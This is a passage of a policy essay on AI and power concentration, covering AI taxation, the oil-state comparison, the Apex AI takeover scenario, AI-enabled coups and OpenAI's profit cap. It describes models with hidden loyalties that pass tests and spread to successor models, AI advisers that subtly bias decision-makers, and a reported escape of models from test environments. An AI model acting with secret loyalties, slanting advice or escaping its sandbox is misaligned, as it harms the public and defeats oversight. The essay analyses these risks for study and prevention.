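| People do little of the work but still do the consuming | Irrelevant | Main source | Supporting |
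| AI systems also use up much of what they produce | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main source |

They prefer consumption taxes in the middle stage because a tax on spending reaches people who live on wealth as well as those who live on wages, and it doesn't discourage investment. A tax on chips or robots would make data centres more expensive to build. A token tax could work as a consumption tax, but only if households paid it on their chatbots and factories didn't pay it on the AI that designs their products. Otherwise companies would pass the tax on at each stage of production, and the final customer would pay it several times over.

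Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage. An investor who needs a 5% return will build a $100 million data centre if it earns at least $5 million a year. If a lack of competitors lets it earn $20 million, the extra $15 million is rent, and the government can take most of it without stopping the investor from building. But tax officials have trouble telling rent from a reward for risk, since nine other data centres may have failed where this one succeeded.

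In the last stage, AI systems might run companies and reinvest almost everything they earn, leaving little profit or human spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest. If people take too much now, less grows back, but if they never take any, they gain nothing. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. If that capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 10% a year before tax, people could take $4 trillion in the first year and it would still grow by about 6%.

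These proposals would fund the state, but they would not restore people's bargaining power. If someone lives on a government grant of $20,000 and pays $4,000 of it back in consumption tax, the government doesn't depend on her for revenue, because it has in effect given her $16,000. Someone with her own investments is in a stronger position, because she pays tax with money the government didn't give her.

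Timing might therefore matter, and *Position* argues that governments should pass token taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, offers some encouragement by pointing out that governments introduced the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax after earlier economic changes, though sometimes late. But those governments still needed their people as workers and soldiers. Passing a law early helps only if voters can stop a later government from repealing it.

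### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905. It also had honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cites these as reasons other countries may find its success hard to copy. Drago and Laine regard Norway's path as narrow. But Norway is a much better comparison for rich democracies than Equatorial Guinea is, because they too have working institutions before the new income arrives. An autocracy with leading AI companies, such as China, has more in common with the countries in which oil helped rulers stay in power.

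Even Norway is only a partial test of how governments treat people whose work they do not need. Most of its public revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and its government needs Norwegians to work as nurses, engineers and police officers. No democracy has yet had nearly all of its citizens' work become unnecessary.

People who lose their wages can still vote. Most pensioners no longer work, but politicians still compete for their support, and parties that cut pensions risk losing elections. Pensioners also have working children who expect to grow old, and they can say that they paid for their pensions. If nobody worked, both advantages would weaken, though every voter would have the same interest in a generous grant. In a democracy that majority would be powerful, but it would depend on officials, police and soldiers to carry out its decisions, which is why Kulveit and colleagues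 worry about automating those jobs as well as about wages.

The Gulf states also show that people can be needed and still have no say. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They build the towers, drive the taxis and do much of the office work, so those economies would stop without them. Yet they cannot vote and receive far fewer benefits than citizens, whose work is less important. This is because employers can replace each of them with another foreigner and the state can send them home. Necessary work gives people power only if they are hard to replace and can act together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

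Oil states also need buyers. Their customers abroad mostly earn their money from other work, so a ruler who neglects his own people still depends on prosperous people elsewhere. A fully automated economy might need fewer such customers. Drago and Laine suggest that AI companies, landowners, energy companies and governments could trade mainly with one another and produce whatever their owners want, from weapons to a colony on Mars. That is possible, but today's AI companies are far from that point. Even ChatGPT's free users are valuable to advertisers only because they have money to spend.

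### Why a secure ruler might want productive subjects

Mancur Olson, who compared outside invaders to roving bandits, also gave a reason for optimism about selfish rulers. A bandit who settles and expects to stay gains by taking only part of the harvest, because people who keep some of it will plant again next year. He may also build roads and catch other thieves, since he gets a share of whatever his subjects produce.

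Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this to an AI far more powerful than any government, which gives no weight to human welfare. Say it can seize everything once and get *S*, after which discouraged people produce so little that it gets only *s* a year. Or it can tax them moderately and get *T* every year. If δ is the value it puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, it will tax if

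δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

With *S* at $100 billion, *T* at $40 billion and *s* at $10 billion, the right side is two thirds. The AI will tax if it values a dollar next year at 67 cents or more today. Thompson expects it to be patient because it can back itself up and need not die, so he thinks it would behave like a calculating autocrat. The same reasoning applies to a human who controls AI and feels secure in power.

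He adds two protections for people whose ruler is less secure or less patient. If people can move to a rival's territory, rulers have to compete by taking less. People can also refuse to produce more than they need to live on until the ruler pays in advance, since nobody can steal what they haven't made yet.

All of this requires the ruler to want what people produce. Thompson argues that even an AI that is better at everything might benefit from human work, because its own computing power has more valuable uses. Economists call this comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because the time he saves her is worth more than his salary. But people also need land, food and energy, and a ruler may have other uses for those resources.

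Suppose human output falls by 99%. The three amounts become $1 billion, $0.4 billion and $0.1 billion, and the AI still prefers taxing to a single theft. But if it could earn $5 billion a year by covering people's farmland with solar panels and data centres, it would lose $4.6 billion a year by leaving them there. The AI's patience protected people before, but now it makes their position worse, because a patient ruler gives more weight to income lost in future years.

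The other protections weaken too. A rival ruler has no reason to attract people whose work he doesn't need, and a threat to stop producing is harmless if nobody wants the product. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm people by ignoring them, such as through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. But they would need to offer something useful to it, and by then they would have little except the land they lived on, which it would be strong enough to take.

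## The Apex AI scenario: from wealth to political power

The rulers of oil states already commanded soldiers and police when the oil money arrived. An AI company has neither, and it operates under laws that other people make. If it captured the income from knowledge work, its owners would be very rich, but they would still need a way to turn money into political power.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how an American company called Apex AI might turn its wealth into political power. Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. She calls the scenario very stylised and says events could go many other ways. But it is specific enough that we can ask what Apex gains at each stage and what would normally stop it.

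### From a research lead to a quiet takeover

In 2029, Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. This starts an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Apex gains a lead of a few months. It also needs its researchers less, so they can no longer threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. At first, competition limits what Apex can do with its lead, because rivals, including some in China, start their own intelligence explosions within months.

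The American government then ends the competition at home. It fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under Project Fortress. A classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives runs the project. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and data analysis. It needs only two of the other six members to win a vote, and all six rely on its AI for advice. For this to happen, Congress, the courts and the press would have to accept a secret body in which executives help regulate their own companies. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, a judge could read the officials' letters and rule against them.

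By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the best models. Congress's control over taxes and spending fails as a check, since politicians who get most of their money from a few companies will hesitate to upset them. But the companies depend on the government too. Many oil exporters nationalised the industry that funded them, and Congress could do the same to Apex, whose data centres are presumably in the United States. The revenue Apex provides would probably protect it only if politicians also believed that moving against it was a bad idea.

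Apex then plans to merge with Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the compute used to train and run American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that weaker models can't detect. Voters who ask their own AI advisers, usually less advanced Apex or Paradox models, are told that the merger serves the national interest.

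Antitrust law would be hard to defeat in this way. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can ask a court to stop a merger, and individual states can sue as well. For the council's forecast to prevent a challenge, all of them would have to trust it or use advisers with the same bias. An economist with an independent model could expose that bias.

By 2035 in the scenario, the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. If the United States began with a quarter of world output, it now has half. The executives of Apex and Paradox could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to, because their AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what other council members see. News and social media also pass through systems they control, so hardly anyone notices how powerful the executives have become. Elections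 might continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes voters choosing whichever candidate offers the nicest handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

Five checks have to fail: competition, outside scrutiny, Congress's control of money, antitrust law and a free press. Suppose each has a one in five chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. But if officials, politicians, judges and journalists all take advice from the same AI, one bias could make all five checks fail, and the chance might be much closer to one in five. So the scenario is more plausible in a country that relies on one or two companies' AI than in one where regulators and newspapers use different systems.

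### The power to refuse

Apex's executives also need far fewer helpers than powerful people have needed in the past. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Hadshar points out that leaders have to convince such a workforce that its work is good, or at least acceptable. People who aren't convinced can resign, strike, talk to a journalist or work badly. With an AI workforce, leaders would not have to convince anyone.

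If a plan needs *n* people, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

*chance of secrecy* = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, a plan that needs 10,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret. The chance is 37% for a plan that needs 1,000 people and 99% for one that needs ten.

The formula makes large workforces look safer than they are. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so they could hardly object to it. People also tend to do what their colleagues do, so a thousand of them may all stay silent. Refusal is a better protection when people can see what an order means, as a soldier ordered to surround parliament can and a clerk processing one form may not.

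People who lose their jobs might still be able to withhold data that AI companies use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and ordinary users bargain over this data as groups. One reporter who withdraws her articles has little leverage, but all of a country's newspapers together might get payment or a say in how companies use their work. Like the analyst's skill, though, data gives people bargaining power only while AI companies need it. Human-level AI could do much of its own research and reporting, and companies can often copy published information without asking.

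### AI-enabled coups

Hadshar thinks a small group could gain extreme power by seizing existing institutions, by becoming rich enough to bypass them, or by keeping other people from understanding what is happening. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar discuss the first route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader or have secret loyalties, and about exclusive access to the best AI.

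In the simplest case, a president gets military AI trained to obey him instead of the law. He could then order it to arrest the opposition, without needing soldiers who might refuse. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal AI weapon with no human in the loop by 2030. Such a weapon would not make a coup possible by itself, because a government could buy a few autonomous missiles and still depend on human soldiers for nearly everything else.

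A secret loyalty is harder to spot. A company might train a model that behaves normally in tests but helps its chief executive when it matters. If the model then helps to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually buy thousands of drones that all share it. Researchers have trained AI models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in many situations, study its internal workings and search its training data for signs of tampering. But they need access to do this, and if the developer is far ahead, the auditors' own AI may be too weak to help.

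Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consciences provide. But whoever can retrain the system could remove this protection. Governments may also not want it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

Exclusive access would help plotters because others could not match their planning or detect what they were doing. With a large enough lead in hacking, they could take over or disable many of a country's military AI systems at once. Hadshar also says AI might become so good at strategy and persuasion that it could talk people into giving up power, though she admits this sounds even more like science fiction.

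Mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely slide into dictatorship by other means. But where coups do happen, the plotters may need very few people. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, although French troops restored him within days. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains such successes by treating a coup as a coordination game. Each commander wants to avoid fighting on the losing side, so he waits to see what the others will do. If the plotters can make everyone believe they have already won, hardly anyone resists.

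In a mature democracy, officers expect one another to defend the constitution, so someone who announces a coup on television will probably be jailed the same day. This expectation protects the country as long as officers command the weapons. Machines that obey one person would follow that person's orders regardless of which side seemed likely to win. AI could therefore make coups possible in countries where they now look hopeless, but only after those countries have handed much of their armed forces over to machines.

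### Keeping people from understanding

Someone planning to concentrate power would benefit from going unnoticed. Companies and governments can keep their best AI secret, and progress may be so fast that only people with the best systems can follow it. AI advisers may also favour the companies that built them, whether by design or because of careless training. AI could run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, with arguments tailored to that member and an offer of help with re-election.

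Hadshar calls this the least studied of the three dangers and thinks it probably would not lead to extreme concentration by itself. People may already be good at resisting manipulation, and AI may not get much better at manipulating them. Yet the Apex scenario relies on this danger, the one with the least evidence, more than on force or money. Apex never stages a coup, and it keeps its wealth because politicians and voters trust biased advice.

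### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The economic route would need neither deception nor force if one country or company became richer than everyone else combined. If its share of world output is *s*, it grows at a rate *g* and everyone else grows at a rate *h*, its share after *t* years is

*share* = *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* / [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)^*t*]

The table assumes that it starts with 1% of world output and that everyone else grows by 3% a year.

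| Its growth per year | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 140 |
| 30% | 20 | 40 |
| 100% | 7 | 14 |

No company produces 1% of world output today. Walmart has the largest revenue, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion. That share overstates its output, because most of the revenue pays for goods that other firms made. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, or 0.06%.

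The lead also has to last. If the company starts with a 1% share and grows by 30% a year for ten years before the rest of the world matches its growth rate, its share will stop at about 9%. If the rest of the world catches up after four months, about as fast as open-weight models did in 2026, its share will reach only 1.08%.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers growth that keeps speeding up. Once machines can do all work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output, which pays for more workers. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

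*growth rate* = *k* × *output*

where *k* is a constant. If a $30 trillion economy grows by 3% a year, a $10 trillion economy grows by only 1%. The larger one therefore pulls further ahead, even if both have the same AI. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth much.

The model treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. If the United States had a quarter of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, together they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already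 have more than half. In the Apex scenario, the United States reaches half just as the executives become able to dictate terms abroad.

The leader would also depend on trade, because no country makes everything it needs. If America cut itself off, for example, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines output everywhere falling to a third of its previous level after a sudden break in trade. The leader might accept that loss if its economy could double in a year or less, or it might separate more slowly. It could also threaten a break to get better terms from its trading partners.

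Davidson finds it harder to see how the leader would keep its technology to itself. American AI would earn the most by working with factories and workers all over the world, most of them abroad. It might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Washington could forbid American companies to sell AI services abroad, but they would lose much of their revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors. A group that had seized the government would find it easier to impose a ban, so a coup could come before the United States dominated other countries economically.

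Members of a coalition that outgrew everyone else would also have reason to fear one another. If 51 of 100 equally rich people excluded the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later exclude the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the coalition together, and if the coalition were a single country, its government could stop any part from breaking away.

A company would find it much harder than a country to amass more physical capital than the rest of the world, because it would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then a great many factories, mines and machines. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion of it, had nine months before rivals caught up, and owned machines that could copy themselves and double in number every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. But Davidson first estimated that such capital would double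 only about once a year after human-level AI arrived. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because an intelligence explosion might produce AI that can improve machines much faster, but he still considers success unlikely.

Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force, though he says a government would have strong security reasons to stop a company from building so much industry. The data centre attacks of 2026 suggest that force is a serious obstacle even for a country trying to build that much. A state that expected to lose all its influence might risk attacking a nuclear power.

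### Who could use the best models in 2026?

Several AI companies restricted access to some of their models' most powerful abilities in 2026, mainly because the models had become so good at hacking. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was the first AI company to do this with a new model.

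In February, OpenAI began a trial that gave trusted users better access for defensive work. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported that by August OpenAI had split its security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers and reserved a more advanced model for the higher one. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra generally but give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber features. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wanted to help companies defend themselves without helping attackers, and it also expected to make a lot of money from sales to them.

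In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and exploiting security flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders have verified little of them so far. If they are right, the case for restricting access to the model is strong. Linux runs a large part of the world's servers, and criminals with the same model could have searched for those flaws before anyone fixed them. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers and proposed fixes.

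The same restriction gives a few people a dangerous advantage. Until users install the fixes, OpenAI's staff and partners know ways into computers that most defenders can't find. Someone inside the company who wanted to break into a government's systems would have a better chance than any outsider. Hadshar accepts that limited access could be very good if it prevents catastrophic misuse, but warns that it could leave only a few executives or officials with the most powerful AI. She proposes sharing AI widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving it to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors.

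OpenAI has partly done this. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, the European Union's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the users of its cyber models or tools. Companies such as Mozilla and Cisco also use GPT-6 Cyber. These users have different interests and would be unlikely to help OpenAI seize power. But OpenAI chooses them, and using a model doesn't let them inspect how OpenAI trained it, so they could not rule out a secret loyalty.

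Some security researchers think the limits are too strict. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, they complain that defenders with restricted access are at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Wider access would help these defenders and reduce OpenAI's advantage, but it would also help attackers who lack good models.

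The restrictions of 2026 are much milder than those in the Apex scenario. They mainly cover hacking, and OpenAI announced them publicly and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers in its higher tier within weeks. A company that secretly kept a much better general model for itself would be closer to Apex, because the model would also help it in business, lobbying and research.

Similar trade-offs arise over who should develop AI. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. But companies and governments might take reckless risks to become that developer. Stricter government oversight could stop a company from seizing power but also make it easier for officials to do so. Hadshar favours audits that look for tampering, partly because they would protect against people seeking power and AI systems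 with harmful aims of their own.

### Money, armies and hostile populations

Wealth rarely brings command of an army, so a billionaire who can fund a candidate still can't order a brigade to surround parliament. One exception was the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. An AI company might gain similar control by supplying the software that runs a country's weapons, but it would need a hidden way to direct them. Anthropic had no such control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

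Controlling the weapons may still not be enough to control a country. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* repeats the common explanation that democracy rose because guns made large armies of ordinary people more useful than a few armoured knights, so rulers needed popular support. Robot soldiers could end that need. One reader objected that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the knights' dominance by about 1500, but democracy took centuries more to spread. The timing suggests that weapons are at most part of the explanation.

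Another reader argued that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or drive out the people nearby. This is a good reason to think that even a ruler with robots would want people to accept his rule. But his need for acceptance would protect them only if he was unwilling to commit mass murder or still wanted something from them.

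People who want to seize power also have to trust their AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository. Someone planning a coup would have to give such systems weapons, and might have no human soldiers to call on if the systems disobeyed. Training AI to be more obedient would reduce this risk, which could remove one deterrent to a coup.

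Wide access to AI would make a quiet takeover harder. If competition continues, voters and journalists will have better advisers too, and could ask several companies' models whether a merger serves the national interest. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models alone would spread power, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people need money to run the open ones. A newspaper that can afford ten copies of a model can't do as much as a company that runs ten million, but it can still check an economic forecast for bias if its model is capable enough. A four-month-old model may be good enough, unless AI has improved enormously in those four months.

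## OpenAI's profit cap: sharing the returns in advance

People will have little to bargain with once they have lost their wages to AI, so they would do better to secure a share of its returns beforehand. Owners may also be more willing to promise away most of a fortune while they are still unlikely to make it. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it had about 100 employees and no commercial products.

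### The cap of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which can't sell shares. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff, so they set up a company that could take investors' money but remained under the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a limit, and anything above that would belong to the non-profit. The first investors' limit was 100 times what they had put in.

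TechCrunch pointed out that an investor's $10 million would have to turn into $1 billion before the cap applied. Some people doubted that such a company would differ much from any other AI start-up. OpenAI answered that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

The 100-fold limit covered only the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and aimed to get back $92 billion, about seven times as much, according to court documents reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount", which probably refers to the cap, although it sounds more like a hope than a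 limit. The University of Michigan, an early investor, has a target redemption amount of $2 billion on $20 million, exactly 100 times its investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

### Shares instead of a cap

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes as 26% for the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. The company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue its stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold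 after 15 years.

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started 2025 with about $14 million.

According to an unverified shareholder list that Particle News described after OpenAI's March 2026 fundraising, the Foundation holds 25.8% of the company, Microsoft 26.79% and the Japanese investor SoftBank 11.66%. OpenAI has since been negotiating to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. At that valuation, a 25.8% stake would be worth about $320 billion.

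### What the non-profit gave up

To compare the two arrangements, imagine that someone buys the whole company for a price *V* and the owners divide the money. If *C* is the most that all investors and employees together may receive under their caps, the non-profit gets

*under the cap* = *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is below *C*

*with its shares* = 0.26 × *V*

The two are equal when *V* = *C* / 0.74. This ignores the warrant, taxes and any future sale of new shares, and it assumes OpenAI would be worth the same either way.

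OpenAI has not published the total of its caps, so *C* is a guess. If the investors who put in $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted Microsoft's multiple of seven, they and Microsoft together could have received about $955 billion. The table rounds this up to $1 trillion to allow for everyone else's caps.

| Sale price | Non-profit's money if the caps stay at $1 trillion | If the caps grow by 20% a year for ten years | With 26% of the shares |
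|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | Nothing | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With fixed caps, the two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit at about $1.35 trillion, slightly above the valuation OpenAI is now seeking. Beyond that, the cap is much better for the non-profit. If the caps added up to $2 trillion instead, the two would be equal at $2.7 trillion.

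The table's third column shows the rising caps because OpenAI loosened the caps before it abolished them. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. California Insider describes a Microsoft memo from January 2023 that includes the same increase in the company's target. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years. After ten years, a $1 trillion cap would be $6.2 trillion, and the non-profit would do equally well under either arrangement only at a price of $8.4 trillion. After fifteen years, a $10 trillion sale would leave the non-profit with nothing under the rising cap. The shares were therefore a worse deal for the non-profit than the original 2019 caps, but quite possibly a better one than the loosened caps still in place by 2025.

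The warrant would help the Foundation most at very high share prices. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the share price would have to rise to match a valuation of roughly $5 trillion, or more if the company issues new shares. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but doesn't say how much.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI would be worth the same with a cap. The non-profit would get $2.6 trillion from its shares if OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, and the same amount if a capped OpenAI sold for $3.6 trillion. So replacing a fixed cap with ordinary shares benefits the non-profit only if it makes OpenAI nearly three times as valuable. It might, since an AI company that runs out of money for compute could soon be worth very little.

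### Why the promise was hard to keep

A cap limits the payoff from the rare, enormous successes that make risky investments worthwhile. Say an investor puts $1 billion into an AI company that has a 90% chance of failing, a 9% chance of returning five times her money and a 1% chance of returning a hundred times. On average she gets back $1.45 billion. With a cap of seven times her money, that average falls to $520 million, so she won't invest.

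OpenAI's need for money grew far beyond the "billions" of 2019. SoftBank made $22.5 billion in funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Sherwood News reported that missing a year-end deadline could also have wrecked the partnership with Microsoft. Five months after the restructuring, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion, nearly ten times what Microsoft had invested by early 2023.

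Competitors made the cap harder to keep. Engineers and investors who disliked capped returns could go to a company that offered ordinary shares. If enough had left, the profits from AI would have gone to companies that had promised the public less. This gave OpenAI a respectable argument for dropping the cap, and any company that limits its profits when its competitors don't will be able to make the same argument. A limit on every AI company would have avoided the problem, but only governments could have imposed one.

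The people who could change the cap also had good reasons to do so. When OpenAI offered an investor a higher limit, it got money immediately and the investor got a chance at larger returns later. This could leave less for the people the non-profit might have helped in the future, who had no part in the negotiations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in 2019 by letting only directors without a financial stake vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. But a director who owns no shares may still prefer weakening the cap to letting the company fall behind. The announcement also said that OpenAI "may update our implementation as the world changes".

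Outsiders had some influence. OpenAI had considered ending the non-profit's control altogether, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a coalition of critics, Eyes on OpenAI, that formed in response. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year, and the company made several changes as a result. The non-profit kept its power to appoint directors but lost its claim to everything above the caps.

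Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, sued over its conversion into a profit-making business. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had filed too late (Fortune, 2026). The jury did not decide whether the conversion was lawful. It also left open whether donors to a non-profit AI laboratory can challenge such a conversion, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but almost none of the people it is meant to benefit could sue over it.

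### Was it a fair exchange?

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), argues that the non-profit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it would have received nothing until investors had collected their full returns, which might have taken decades or never happened. Now it gains whenever the company does. The non-profit plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from AI's dangers. At Musk's trial, OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly pointed out that the non-profit's stake was worth about $200 billion (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

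Critics reply that the Foundation's control exists mainly on paper. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls OpenAI "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, which one of them was due to leave within a year. If the Foundation had to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they sit on.

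The Foundation's wealth is also mostly in shares, which it has to sell before it can spend much. It could sell them without losing control, because it has special voting rights to appoint the directors. So far it has spent very little. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it doesn't count as private.

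If OpenAI becomes an ordinary large company, the Foundation will have done well from the exchange. But the cap was meant for a company that captured a large part of the world's income, and in that case the Foundation's 26% leaves most of the money with investors.

### Other promises and public funds

Other designs share the returns differently:

| Design | Who pays | When it applies | Who can undo it |
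|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2019 cap | Investors and staff | Once they reach their limits | OpenAI and its investors |
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign it | Once profits are enormous | The company, unless someone can enforce the contract |
| Alaska's fund | Oil companies, through royalties | As soon as they produce oil | Legislators for the dividend, voters for the fund itself |
| Altman's 5% stake | Shareholders of leading AI companies | As soon as they hand over shares | A later government that sells the shares |
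| Sanders's 50% stake | Shareholders of major AI companies | Once Congress passes it | A later Congress |

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away part of its profits if they exceed a very high threshold, set as a share of world output. If the clause required 20% of profits above 1% of world output, a company that earned $2 trillion in a world economy of $110 trillion would give away $180 billion, and one that earned $100 billion would give away nothing. Unlike OpenAI's cap, the clause lets investors keep most of even the largest profits, so it should deter fewer investors. But signing is voluntary, and a company rich enough to owe the money could afford a long fight over whether it has to pay.

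No leading AI company is known to have signed one. Anthropic has instead pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion. The fund is part of the company, and Anthropic had not said who would run the fund or who would benefit from it. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the pledge but found it too abstract to judge.

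Alaska could share its oil revenue without relying on anyone's goodwill, because the state owns much of the land the oil comes from. Its constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Although the dividend is popular, the governor cut it roughly in half in 2016 to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

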